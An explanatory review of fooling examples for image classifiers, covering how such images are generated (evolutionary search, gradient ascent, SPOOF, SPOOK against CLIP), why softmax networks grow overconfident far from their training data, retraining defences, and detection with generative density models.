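# Detecting Fooling Examples with Generative Models

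## What is a fooling example, and how does it differ from other inputs that mislead a classifier?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits. A fooling example is an input that people recognise as none of those classes but that the classifier labels with high confidence. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) proposed the name in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, along with "fooling image" for pictures.

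LeNet is a small neural network that reads handwritten digits. It learned from the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a standard collection, and gets only 0.94% of the test digits wrong. Yet Nguyen and colleagues used random mutation and selection to produce images of static that LeNet labels as digits with near-certainty. It labels one of these, a grey square 28 pixels on a side, a 6 with 99.99% confidence. They produced such images for every digit from 0 to 9.

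A postal clerk who saw that square on an envelope would set it aside. One way to let software do the same is to pair the classifier with a generative model, which models the training data themselves and not only how labels depend on them. The system then refuses any input that is too improbable under the generative model.

### How a classifier arrives at 99.99%

A network such as LeNet computes one score for each class. The scores can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a last step called softmax converts them into probabilities. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the recipe: take the exponential of each score, which makes every value positive, then divide by the total. If $o_i$ is the score for class $i$, its probability is

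$$p_i = \frac{\exp(o_i)}{\sum_j \exp(o_j)}$$

The classifier's confidence is the largest of these probabilities, the definition that Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, also uses.

Suppose a network gives three classes scores of 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of −10, −11 and −12 give the same probabilities, because only the differences between scores matter. A network can therefore give every class a very low score and still be highly confident in the class with the highest one. With ten digits, it reaches 99.99% confidence if one score exceeds each of the other nine by about 11.4.

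Softmax relies on the assumption that every input belongs to one of the known classes, which *Radial Prediction Layer* (2019) and many other works call the closed-world assumption. The review *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020) describes the effect geometrically: softmax divides the whole input space, including vast regions with no training data, among the known classes.

*Fitted Learning* (Kardan and Stanley, 2016) gives a one-dimensional example in which a classifier separates apples from watermelons by weight. It learns from two apples, of 0.2 and 0.25 kg, and two watermelons, of 5.25 and 7.3 kg, and places the boundary at about 2.75 kg. A 2.5 kg fruit lies near the boundary, so the classifier calls it an apple with reduced confidence. A 50 kg fruit lies far from the boundary, and most classifiers trained this way would call it a watermelon, though quite possibly no such fruit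 exists.

The closest softmax can come to "none of these" is an even spread, with 10% on each digit. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, say they would prefer a nearly even spread for meaningless inputs. Ordinary training does little to encourage this, because each training image has a single correct label at probability one. Valdenegro-Toro points out that this pushes the network's probabilities towards one, regardless of whether it may be wrong. An even spread would also be ambiguous, since a very badly written digit could produce it too.

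Softmax forces a classifier's probabilities to sum to one, which explains some of its false confidence on meaningless images but not all of it. Goodfellow and colleagues generated 10,000 images of pure Gaussian noise, without searching for misleading ones, and counted an error whenever an MNIST classifier gave any digit a probability above 0.5. A maxout network, a common design at the time, erred on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8% on its errors. When they replaced softmax with ten independent yes-or-no outputs, which allowed the classifier to reject every digit, the error rate fell to 68%.

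### Fooling, adversarial and merely unfamiliar inputs

An adversarial example is a real, recognisable input that someone has altered slightly, in the direction most likely to make the classifier give the wrong label. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, write it as $x' = x + \delta$, where $x$ is the original, $\delta$ is a change no larger than some small limit $\epsilon$, and the classifier labels $x'$ differently from $x$. This can work even when the limit is tiny. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the label GoogLeNet gave to a photograph by shifting pixel values by about the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image file, which is too little for anyone to notice. A fooling example has no original to compare with, and it can differ from real images by any amount.

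A classifier can also give confident labels to natural unfamiliar inputs, which nobody designed to mislead it, such as a letter of the alphabet given to a digit reader or a photograph of an object from outside the list of classes. Valdenegro-Toro tests a network trained on MNIST digits with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and finds that its uncertainty is very low on some of the clothing pictures and high on some genuine digits.

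Fooling examples and natural unfamiliar inputs are both out-of-distribution, meaning they do not come from the distribution that produced the training data. Adversarial examples are harder to categorize. Karunanayake and colleagues distinguish a "semantic shift", where the input belongs to a class that was not in the training data, from a "covariate shift", where the class is familiar and only the appearance has changed. They classify adversarial examples as a covariate shift.

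| Input | Who made it | What a person sees | What a correct system should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling example | Usually someone searching for an image that gets high confidence, though random noise can be enough | Static or an abstract pattern, belonging to no known class | Refuse to label it |
| Adversarial example | Someone who altered a real input | The original object, apparently unchanged | Give the original label, or failing that refuse |
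| Natural unfamiliar input | Nobody with a classifier in mind | Often a perfectly recognisable thing that is not on the list | Refuse to label it, and perhaps pass it to a person |

The last column shows why it is useful to keep the kinds apart. A system that refuses an adversarial 3 avoids a mistake but also fails to read a digit that is still legibly a 3. Static has no right label, so the system should refuse it. The system should also refuse natural unfamiliar inputs, but they call for a different follow-up. Many unknown objects may mean that the classifier needs a new class, whereas a lot of optimised static suggests that somebody is tampering with it. Telling these two kinds of input apart in practice is harder than refusing both.

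Real cases do not always fit the table. Karunanayake and colleagues cite the fatal Tesla crash of May 2016 near Williston, Florida, in which the car's vision system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. Trailers are common objects, and nobody had designed this one to mislead a car. Karunanayake and colleagues call the case a "natural adversarial example", but the definition above seems to rule out that term because it requires a deliberate alteration.

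### "Rubbish", and what counts as fooling

The problem predates the term "fooling example". *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits* (Denker, Gardner et al., 1988) described a system for reading digits from US mail that rejected a small percentage of them as unclassifiable and made very few errors on the rest. By 1993 unwanted inputs were being called "rubbish", as in the title of Bromley and Denker's *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"*.

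Goodfellow and colleagues define rubbish class examples as degenerate inputs that a person would place in none of the training categories, and they credit Nguyen and colleagues with making the idea popular again under the name "fooling images". *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs* (2017) still uses the older term, "rubbish images". One of its networks labels these images with an average confidence of 98.5%, while other versions of the same model give them about 10%, which is what each of the ten digits would get if the probability were spread evenly.

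The traditional remedy was to add an output class for rubbish, so that a digit classifier would have eleven classes. Kardan and Stanley see two drawbacks. Producing accurate examples of inputs that belong to none of the original classes would require access to the process that generates the inputs that do belong. Non-digits also outnumber digits so heavily that the extra class would swamp the others in training. The second drawback seems to me less damaging in principle than the first, since one can always sample fewer non-digits, but a small sample would leave most kinds of non-digit uncovered.

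Authors also disagree about how much the newer term covers. For Kardan and Stanley, a fooling example is any input from outside the training distribution that gets a confident label, which includes the 50 kg fruit and a shirt that a digit reader calls an 8. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (Lai and Jin, 2025) requires the input to look nonsensical or unrecognisable to people, which excludes the shirt but includes plain noise, however it was produced. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) limits the term further, to unrecognisable images that someone synthesised to get a confident label for a chosen class.

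For work on detectors, the practical way to define a fooling example is by the image's appearance and the classifier's confidence, because a detector receives only the image and has no information about how it was made. But the choice of definition affects how to interpret results. Rejecting random noise is much easier than rejecting deliberately optimised images, and under the looser definitions both count as success against fooling examples.

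### Models of the data

A standard classifier learns $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a label $y$ given an input $x$. Many generative models instead assign the input itself a density, or likelihood, $p(x)$, which is higher where training data are more plentiful. *Radial Prediction Layer* defines a "novel" input as one for which $p(x)$ under the training distribution is close to zero. A good density model of the fruit data would give the 50 kg fruit a value near zero, no matter which side of the boundary it falls on. Unlike a probability, a density can exceed 1. For images, the values are so extreme that researchers usually work with the logarithm and compare one input with another.

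An autoencoder consists of an encoder network, which compresses an input to a short code, and a decoder network, which rebuilds the input from that code. The space of possible codes is the latent space, and the distance between the input and the rebuilt version is the reconstruction error. An autoencoder trained only on digits should rebuild digits well and, ideally, static badly. It does not by itself estimate the probability density of inputs.

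A variational autoencoder adds the missing probabilities. Its encoder maps each input to a distribution over codes, with a centre and a spread, and training pulls these distributions towards a prior whose form is chosen in advance. The prior is often a single Gaussian, a bell curve in several dimensions. A Gaussian mixture prior combines several Gaussians, for instance one for each digit. The model gives a lower bound on the log density of an input, and it can generate a new image by decoding a code drawn from the prior.

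A normalising flow passes the image through a chain of reversible steps, without compressing it, until it resembles simple random noise with the same number of dimensions. Because each step is reversible and stretches or squeezes space by a known amount, the flow can calculate the image's exact density.

Diffusion models are trained to remove varying amounts of noise added to images. They generate a new image by starting from pure noise and repeating the removal many times. A detector can use a diffusion model by adding noise to a suspect input and measuring how closely the model restores it.

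### Refusing, and keeping score

A selective classifier can refuse to label an input. The simplest version, softmax response, refuses whenever confidence falls below a threshold, and *Selective Probabilistic Classifier Based on Hypothesis Testing* (2021) uses it as a baseline because it performs well for such a simple method. Softmax response accepts the static "6" because LeNet assigns it 99.99% confidence, and a threshold strict enough to refuse it would also refuse every genuine digit with lower confidence. Generative models provide other quantities to threshold, such as density or reconstruction error.

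At any threshold, the detector will refuse some ordinary inputs and accept some inputs it should have refused. The false positive rate measures one of these errors, but which one depends on the paper. *MorphSNN* (2026) treats out-of-distribution inputs as the positives, so its false positives are ordinary inputs that the detector wrongly refuses. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats ordinary inputs as the positives, so its false positives are out-of-distribution inputs that the detector wrongly accepts. Both report "FPR95", the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector correctly classifies 95% of the positives. With 1,000 digits and 1,000 fooling images, an FPR95 of 20% means that the detector refuses 200 digits under the first convention and accepts 200 fooling images under the second.

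AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this confusion and does not depend on any one threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random out-of-distribution input as more suspect than a random ordinary one. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) notes that a value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. Below 0.5, the detector more often than not rates out-of-distribution inputs as more normal than ordinary ones. But a working system has to run at one threshold, where two detectors with the same high AUROC can let through very different numbers of fooling images.

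## How are fooling images made, and do classifiers still accept them?

The grey square that LeNet labels a 6 came from an evolutionary algorithm, which makes randomly altered copies of images and keeps those that score best. Here the score is the classifier's confidence in some class. Nguyen and colleagues tried two versions of this algorithm and a third method, gradient ascent. None of the three takes into account whether the image looks like a real object.

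### Evolved static, evolved patterns and gradient ascent

Both evolutionary searches use the MAP-Elites algorithm, which stores the best image found so far for each class. At each step it picks a stored image at random, mutates it and passes the result to the classifier. If the classifier's confidence in any class is higher than it was for that class's stored image, the new image replaces the old one. An image evolved for one class can therefore become the ancestor of another class's best image. The search needs the classifier's output probabilities but not its weights.

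The first version evolves the pixels directly. Each pixel starts at a random value and mutates independently of its neighbours, so the images look like static. LeNet's median confidence in these images reached 99.99% by 200 generations. Fooling a classifier was harder on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, had a median confidence of only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although the search reached 99% for 45 of the classes.

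The second version evolves a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN, a small network that takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. Its nodes apply simple functions that give the picture regularities. For example, a Gaussian applied to the horizontal coordinate makes the left side mirror the right, and a sine applied to the vertical coordinate makes bands that repeat from top to bottom. Visitors to a website called PicBreeder had already used CPPNs to breed recognisable pictures by choosing the ones they liked, and Nguyen and colleagues hoped that selecting with a classifier instead would also produce recognisable pictures.

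The evolutionary search mostly favoured abstract images. LeNet's median confidence again reached 99.99%. AlexNet's reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, compared with 86.7% on real photographs that it labels correctly.

The patterns are partly related to their labels. Those that LeNet classifies as a 1 tend to contain vertical bars, and AlexNet's "baseball" has red stitching on a white background. Many patterns repeat one motif, and in many of these, deleting some copies slightly lowered the network's confidence. Nguyen and colleagues infer that the networks learn small and medium-sized features more than the overall structure of objects. If so, a picture with dozens of remote-control buttons but no remote control can still be classified as a remote control with high confidence.

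Gradient ascent requires access to the classifier's weights. It calculates how changing each pixel would affect the classifier's confidence in a chosen class, adjusts all the pixels slightly to raise that confidence, and repeats. Nguyen and colleagues started from the average ImageNet picture plus faint noise and continued until AlexNet reached 99.99% confidence. The resulting images were mostly unrecognisable. Penalising extreme or jagged pixel values made them easier to recognise but usually lowered the confidence slightly.

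Some classifiers can be fooled with even less work. Goodfellow and colleagues started with random noise and took a single gradient step towards a chosen class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, this succeeded in 75.3% of attempts on average. An attempt counted as a success if the classifier assigned the chosen class at least 50% confidence. The rate ranged from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for frogs and trucks, and an attacker who fails can try again with new noise. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that evolutionary search was unnecessary, except perhaps on ImageNet, and that the evolved patterns look geometric because of the search method.

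Fooling images made for one network often work on another. Nguyen and colleagues trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights, and evolved patterns against each. Both networks gave the same label to 64.4% of the ImageNet patterns and 46.0% of the MNIST patterns. They both did so with at least 99% confidence for only 6.1% of the ImageNet patterns and 27.3% of the MNIST patterns. Agreement was lower between networks with different designs. AlexNet gave the same label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of the patterns evolved for GoogLeNet, far above the 0.1% expected from guessing.

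Many images fool only the network they evolved on, but averaging several networks did not prevent fooling when Nguyen and colleagues tried it with three networks of different designs. After 4,000 generations, evolution had produced images with an average confidence of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes, and the median confidence over all classes was 65.2%.

### Nearly blank images

The stitching on the "baseball" suggests that the classifier may be responding sensibly to real features of the class. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2020) raise this objection in *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?*. To rule it out, they made sparse fooling images, each a single colour with a few altered pixels. Their search keeps 500 candidate sets of pixel positions and colours, combines them into new candidates, and retains those that raise the classifier's confidence.

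VGG16, a standard convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 gives an all-black image 0% confidence for "plane". Changing five of the 1,024 pixels raises this to 99% on average. Some plain colours need no changes. A ResNet-50 trained on the same data labels a solid green square a plane with 99% confidence. On ImageNet, however, changing five pixels almost never fooled ResNet-50. The best result, found after a much longer search, was a grey image with ten altered pixels that ResNet-50 labelled a centipede with 91% confidence.

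SPOOF, the December 2025 method by Gupta and colleagues, drops the limit on the number of pixels and also simplifies the search:

1. Start with a black image.
2. Choose a pixel and one of its three colour channels at random, and give it a random value.
3. Keep the change if the classifier's confidence in the target class rises, and undo it otherwise.
4. Repeat 50,000 times.

Gupta and colleagues compared SPOOF with their own re-implementation of the two evolutionary searches. They tested AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another. A query is one image passed to the classifier. Query counts below are per class, and confidences are medians over the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

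| Classifier | Patterns, 2,000 queries | Patterns, 50,000 queries | Static, 8,000 queries | Static, 50,000 queries | SPOOF, 50,000 queries | Pixels SPOOF changed | Classes SPOOF fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 90.81% | 99.15% | 25.89% | 99.91% | 96.85% | 2.35% | 89.12% |
| ResNet-50 | 51.62% | 81.82% | 28.67% | 79.51% | 98.02% | 1.25% | 96.04% |
| ViT-B/16 | 79.48% | 92.41% | 95.08% | 99.49% | 99.61% | 3.62% | 100% |

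Judging by the static columns, the original AlexNet search stopped too early. Its median was 21.59%. Gupta and colleagues got a similar figure, 25.89%, with the original settings, but 99.91% with about six times as many queries. The low median therefore no longer looks like a sign that networks trained on large, varied collections of photographs resist static.

Some classes are also harder to fool than the medians suggest. SPOOF's mean confidence is 75.42% on AlexNet and 79.53% on ResNet-50, well below the medians, so a minority of classes must score very low. ViT-B/16 has no such minority, with a mean of 99.41%. It also took the fewest queries to fool, reaching a median of 95% after 13,700. SPOOF works best when it starts from a black image and a little more slowly from a white one. Random noise is the hardest starting point, and ResNet-50 is the most resistant model in that case.

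These are standard research classifiers with public weights, and the newest design dates from 2020. Classifiers of this kind clearly still accept fooling images, which can now be made quickly. SPOOF took between 12 minutes and 1 hour 40 minutes on Nvidia H200 processors to cover all 1,000 classes.

### Tests on models that combine images and text

Many newer systems have no fixed list of classes. CLIP, for example, has an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to give a picture and its caption similar codes. To classify a picture, it compares the picture's code with the codes of captions such as "a photo of a spaniel". *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (Freiberger, 2023) presents single images that score highly for many unrelated captions at once, though people either cannot recognise these images or see no link to the captions.

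The SPOOF idea applies to such models with little change. Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) describe SPOOK in *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity*. It alters a blank image one colour value at a time and keeps the changes that bring the image's code closer to a target code. They measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two codes point in the same direction.

SPOOK attacked CLIP by changing 0.29% of the colour values in a white image, about 440 out of 150,528. The resulting images had a mean similarity of 0.33 to the caption of their target ImageNet class, compared with 0.27 for real photographs of that class. The intended caption was the best match among 1,000 in 94.1% of cases. The same number of random changes left the matches near chance. The attack also succeeded 85.8% of the time on DINOv3, an encoder trained on images without text. On BiomedCLIP, a medical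 version of CLIP, nearly blank images matched the text of radiology reports better than the patients' own X-rays did (0.51 against 0.41).

SPOOK images could fool a search engine that relies on CLIP. The same team added 1,000 of them, one for each class, to a gallery of 1.28 million photographs. When they searched for each class by name, the planted image came first 32.1% of the time. But cropping, blurring, resizing or compressing SPOOK images stops them from working, and they rarely work on a different encoder, even a version of CLIP that differs only in patch size.

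Chat models that accept images seem to respond differently from classifiers, but the evidence is thin. In one case, the SPOOK team gave Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open chat model, a nearly blank image that BiomedCLIP had ranked above 500 real X-rays. The chat model correctly answered that the image was black and had no diagnostic content. In an example from *Know What You do not Know* (2025), GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model, received a photograph obscured by heavy noise. It described pixelated, multicoloured noise and put its confidence at 30%.

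Both answers are desirable, but neither example is a fooling attack on the chat model. SPOOK optimised its image against BiomedCLIP, and its images seldom transfer to other models. The noise on the photograph was not optimised at all. The question to Qwen also asked whether the picture was really a lung X-ray, which hinted that it might not be. A proper test would optimise the image against the chat model's own answers.

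### Why such images exist

Nguyen and colleagues' main hypothesis is that fooling images exist because a classifier assigns each class a very large region of the space of possible images. There are about $10^{1888}$ possible greyscale images of MNIST's size, and the classifier assigns every one to a digit, though nearly all are static. Like the 50 kg fruit, an image far from any boundary between classes can get high confidence, however little it resembles the training data. They suggest that a model of $p(x)$ could identify such an image as improbable.

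Goodfellow and colleagues argue that confidence tends to rise with distance because the layers of most networks are close to linear. This makes the networks easy to train, but a linear score keeps growing as the input moves further in a direction that raises it. If this is the cause, a classifier with no hidden layers should have the same problem. On Gaussian noise, a linear classifier with a softmax output did give some digit a probability above 0.5 in 59.8% of cases.

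A radial basis function (RBF) network accepted none of the fooling images. Its units respond only to inputs near a particular point, so all its scores approach zero far from the data. But such units also generalise poorly to new examples of a familiar class. Goodfellow and colleagues tried several deeper networks with similar units, and those that resisted adversarial examples had high error rates even on their training data.

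Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, turned the linear explanation into a theorem. A ReLU leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers, with or without pooling, divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within region $l$, the class scores are an exactly linear function of the input plus a constant, $f(x) = V^l x + a^l$, where each row of the matrix $V^l$ corresponds to one class.

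The theorem has one condition on the trained network: no matrix $V^l$ may contain two identical rows. Then for almost every input $x$, and for any $\epsilon > 0$ however small, there is a scale factor $\alpha > 0$ and a class $k$ such that

$$\frac{\exp(f_k(\alpha x))}{\sum_{r} \exp(f_r(\alpha x))} \ge 1 - \epsilon$$

and the confidence in $k$ tends to 1 as $\alpha$ grows.

In the proof, multiplying $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$ moves it outwards along a straight line. Since there are finitely many regions and each is convex, the line must eventually enter one region and stay there. Every score then changes at a constant rate as $\alpha$ increases, so the gap between the fastest-growing score and the others keeps widening, which drives that score's softmax probability towards 1. If the two leading scores grow as $3\alpha$ and $2\alpha$, the leader's probability is about 22,000 times the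 other's at $\alpha = 10$. The words "almost every" exclude inputs for which two classes tie for the fastest growth.

Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak, since it is hard to imagine ordinary training producing two identical rows. A more important restriction is that the input must be able to grow without limit. Pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem does not directly cover images.

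Hein and colleagues therefore tested how much random noise had to be scaled up before a classifier became confident about it. The median factor needed for 99.9% confidence was only 1.5 for a classifier trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the legal range. When these values were moved to the nearest legal value, the MNIST classifier still gave more than 95% confidence to 98.7% of the images, and the CIFAR-10 classifier to 99.9%. So high confidence on legal images is common in practice, even though this theorem does not guarantee it.

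Kumano and colleagues prove a result that does respect the limits on brightness, though for simpler models. Take a linear classifier with two classes, and let $\delta_i$ be the amount by which pixel $i$ favours the first class over the second, per unit of brightness. Start with a black image and set the $k$ pixels with the largest positive $\delta_i$ to the maximum brightness $R$. The classifier's confidence in the first class is then at least $M$ whenever

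$$R \sum_{i \in I_k} \delta_i \ge \ln\frac{M}{1-M}$$

where $I_k$ is the set of those $k$ pixels. The right-hand side is 2.2 for 90% confidence and 9.2 for 99.99%. So near-certainty takes only about four times as much evidence as 90% does, and a few more pixels can supply it.

Kumano and colleagues extend the argument to a network with one hidden layer and to a kernel method, and infer that more complex models are more vulnerable. This inference is weaker than the theorems. To show that the effect of extra pixels grows faster in the complex models, they assume that all the relevant weights are positive, which is not true of ordinary networks.

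They also blame max pooling, which keeps the strongest response in each small area of the image and discards its exact position. In their tests on MNIST, a convolutional network with max pooling accepted sparse fooling images on almost any background. Without pooling, the network mostly resisted images on grey and white backgrounds. But for every digit, it gave 100% confidence to sparse images on a black background, which real MNIST digits also have. ViT-B/16 has no max pooling either, yet it is the easiest of SPOOF's three targets to fool.

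ViT-B/16 also fits the ReLU theorem poorly, because transformers of this type use smooth activation functions and multiply signals together, so their scores are not linear within regions. The hypothesis about large class regions fits all of these models, but it is the least precise explanation.

The shape of these regions is less clear. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that misclassified inputs fill broad, continuous areas. The SPOOK team describe their images as lying in isolated pockets, because blending one with a real photograph of its class often lowers the similarity sharply before it recovers. This does not prove that the pockets are isolated, since blending follows only one straight line between the images and another path might avoid the dip. Still, the images' sensitivity to cropping and compression is strong evidence that high similarity does not extend far in every direction.

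### An extra class for fooling images

A classifier may accept fooling images because it has never been trained to reject them. The obvious remedy is to collect some and train it to put them in a separate class. This is the old idea of a rubbish class, with images generated by an attack as its training examples.

Nguyen and colleagues tried retraining LeNet on fooling images. They added 6,000 evolved patterns to the training set as an eleventh class and trained a new network. They then evolved patterns against that network, added 1,000 of them to the training set, and trained another, repeating this until they had 15 networks. Every network read real digits about as well as the first, but evolution still produced patterns that fooled the new networks. Median confidence in these patterns fell to 72.52% for the fourth network and 76.13% for the seventh, but it rebounded each time and was 99.15%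 for the fifteenth. By then fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set.

The same remedy seemed to work on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues added a 1,001st class with 9,000 patterns, about seven times the size of an ordinary class, and trained a new AlexNet. Its median confidence in new patterns evolved to fool it was 11.7%, down from 88.1%, and the network was no worse at recognising photographs. They suspect that CPPN patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits, which are also simple shapes on a plain background. Retraining without the class imbalance did not prevent fooling.

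Gupta and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiment using less computation. They added 10,000 fooling images as a 1,001st class and retrained only the final layer. The table gives the classifier's median confidence on new attacks before and after retraining.

| Attack | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, 2,000 queries | 90.81% → 83.97% | 51.62% → 60.05% | 79.48% → 75.42% |
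| Static, 50,000 queries | 99.91% → 99.72% | 79.51% → 2.60% | 99.49% → 99.95% |
| SPOOF | 96.85% → 97.24% | 98.02% → 99.72% | 99.61% → 99.99% |

SPOOF had 50,000 queries per class before retraining and 150,000 after, so the small increases in the last row do not mean that retraining made the networks easier to fool. But an attacker who makes enough queries can still fool the retrained networks. Retraining clearly worked only for ResNet-50 against static.

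The AlexNet figures for patterns are the most useful comparison, because the attack, the network design and the size of the extra class were all nearly the same as in the original experiment. The median fell by 76 points in the original experiment but by only 7 in this one. The frozen layers are the most likely reason for the smaller drop. The final layer can only draw a new linear boundary through features the network has already learned for telling photographs apart. Training the whole network lets it learn features that identify CPPN patterns.

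Kumano and colleagues offer some support for this. They found that in VGG16's features just before the output layer, sparse fooling images lay close to real photographs of the class they imitated, which leaves little room for a boundary between the two. The explanation is uncertain because the two experiments also differed in other ways, such as training length and the choice of images for the extra class. Frozen features are also sometimes good enough, as ResNet-50's response to static shows.

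Training every layer isn't sufficient either, as the 15 LeNets show. Kumano and colleagues found something similar when they retrained VGG16 four times on CIFAR-10 with sparse images on black backgrounds as an eleventh class. Every retrained network recognised all the held-out sparse images from earlier rounds, but new attacks on the four networks still succeeded 62%, 89%, 35% and 19% of the time, in that order. The extra class had taught the last network to recognise sparse images on black backgrounds, but little about meaningless images in general. When the researchers switched to white backgrounds, attacks on it succeeded 99% of the time.

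In *Out-distribution Training Confers Robustness to Deep Neural Networks*, Abbasi and Gagné (2018) trained a digit classifier with an extra "dustbin" class of natural images, in this case pictures of printed letters. It rejected 99.96% of new letters, which an ordinary classifier accepts with about 86% confidence. However, the new letters came from the same collection as the training letters, so the result does not show how the classifier would handle static or SPOOF's nearly blank images.

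A stronger approach is to include the attacker's search in training. Hein and colleagues dropped the extra class and trained classifiers to spread their confidence evenly over the existing classes when the input is noise. With plain noise in training, a CIFAR-10 classifier's mean confidence on new noise fell from 82.5% to the ideal 10%. But when they optimised the noise to raise that classifier's confidence, the mean rose to 98.5%. They then trained another classifier on noise optimised against it at every step, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its mean confidence on optimised noise was 11.2%, even though the search used in testing ran for five times as many steps as the one in training, and its accuracy on real photographs did not suffer.

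This is the best result of any retraining method here, but it covers a limited set of images, because the test search was confined to images close to the kind of noise used in training. Larger changes could still produce high confidence. When Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise and moved it back into the allowed range of pixel values, a house-number classifier trained this way still gave more than 95% confidence to half of the images. The training also didn't lower mean confidence on some natural unfamiliar inputs. On photographs from CIFAR-100, a companion set with different classes, the CIFAR-10 classifier's mean confidence was 76.4% with and without the training.

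## Why might a model of the data catch what a classifier misses?

Retraining on fooling images helps mainly against fooling images of the same kinds. A generative model could avoid this problem because it learns only from ordinary data, so nobody has to predict what an attacker will make. In discussing their results, Nguyen and colleagues proposed modeling the joint distribution $p(x, y)$ of images and labels, which gives both the classifier's $p(y \mid x)$ and the density $p(x)$. They expected $p(x)$ to be low for fooling images, which would let a system discount the classifier's confidence. They did not test this because the generative models of the time scaled poorly to data like ImageNet.

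### How the density cancels out

Bayes' rule connects the two quantities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)}, \qquad p(x) = \sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')\,p(y')$$

Here $p(x \mid y)$ is the density of inputs within class $y$, and $p(y)$ is how common that class is. To compare two classes $a$ and $b$, divide one class probability by the other:

$$\frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(b \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid a)\,p(a)}{p(x \mid b)\,p(b)}$$

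The density $p(x)$ cancels out of the class probabilities. If an input became a million times rarer in every class, its class probabilities would stay the same, so even a perfect classifier's confidence cannot show whether an input is common or nearly impossible. Softmax also removes $p(x)$. If the score for each class is the logarithm of $p(x \mid y)\,p(y)$, softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, which is $p(x)$.

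Suppose the input is a single number $x$ and there are two equally common classes, A and B. Inputs from class A follow a bell curve centred on −1, and inputs from class B follow one centred on 1, both with a standard deviation of 1. The probability that an input $x$ belongs to class B is then $1/(1 + e^{-2x})$, and $p(x)$ is the average of the two curves.

| $x$ | Probability of class B | $p(x)$ |
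|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

An input of 10 is nine standard deviations from the centre of class B and eleven from the centre of class A. Its log scores are about −42 for class B and −62 for class A, so it fits both classes very badly, but the gap of 20 makes the classifier almost certain that it belongs to class B. A density threshold would reject this input. Refusing every input with $p(x)$ below 0.01 excludes everything beyond about 3.45 in either direction, along with about 0.7% of genuine inputs.

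The row for $x = 0$ shows why a system still needs the classifier's confidence. The density is highest there, yet the two classes are equally likely. Density can identify inputs unlike the training data, but not ordinary inputs that are ambiguous.

A generative model's probabilities sum to one over all images, so it can give a high probability to only a tiny fraction of them. But a classifier can be confident about every possible image, because its probabilities sum to one over the classes, separately for each image.

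This argument applies to the true density, but a detector has only an estimate, and some generative models give high density to images quite unlike their training data. The searches in the previous section also did not use $p(x)$. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for images that get both high confidence from the classifier and high density from the generative model.

### An early version for spacecraft antennas

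Smyth, in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, made much the same argument two decades before Nguyen and colleagues. Smyth worked on the large antennas that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory uses to track spacecraft. A neural network classified sensor readings as normal operation or one of three common faults, but thousands of rarer faults were possible. Smyth therefore added an "unknown" state and used Bayes' rule to calculate its probability:

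$$p(\text{unknown} \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{unknown})\,p(\text{unknown})}{p(x \mid \text{unknown})\,p(\text{unknown}) + p(x \mid \text{known})\,p(\text{known})}$$

Smyth modeled the density for known states with a mixture of ten Gaussians fitted to the training data. There were no data for unknown states, so Smyth assumed their density was uniform over the allowed range of readings. The alternative is to set a threshold on the known density, but Smyth points out that choosing one directly is also hard.

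Modeling unknown inputs as evenly spread is equivalent to setting a threshold on the density for the known classes. In the bell-curve example, suppose 1% of inputs are of unknown origin and are spread evenly between −20 and 20. "Unknown" then becomes the more probable explanation wherever the density for the known classes falls below about 0.00025. The 1% and the range together determine this threshold.

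In one trial, Smyth's system, which combined a classifier with a generative model, assigned about two minutes of readings to the unknown state. Smyth checked the sensor data and found large disturbances that nobody had introduced. A classifier without the generative model also detected an abnormality but labelled it as one of the known faults. Smyth then tested the combined system on faults left out of the classifier's training, and it classed all of them as unknown. A generative model alone detected unknown states about as well but was much worse at telling the known ones apart.

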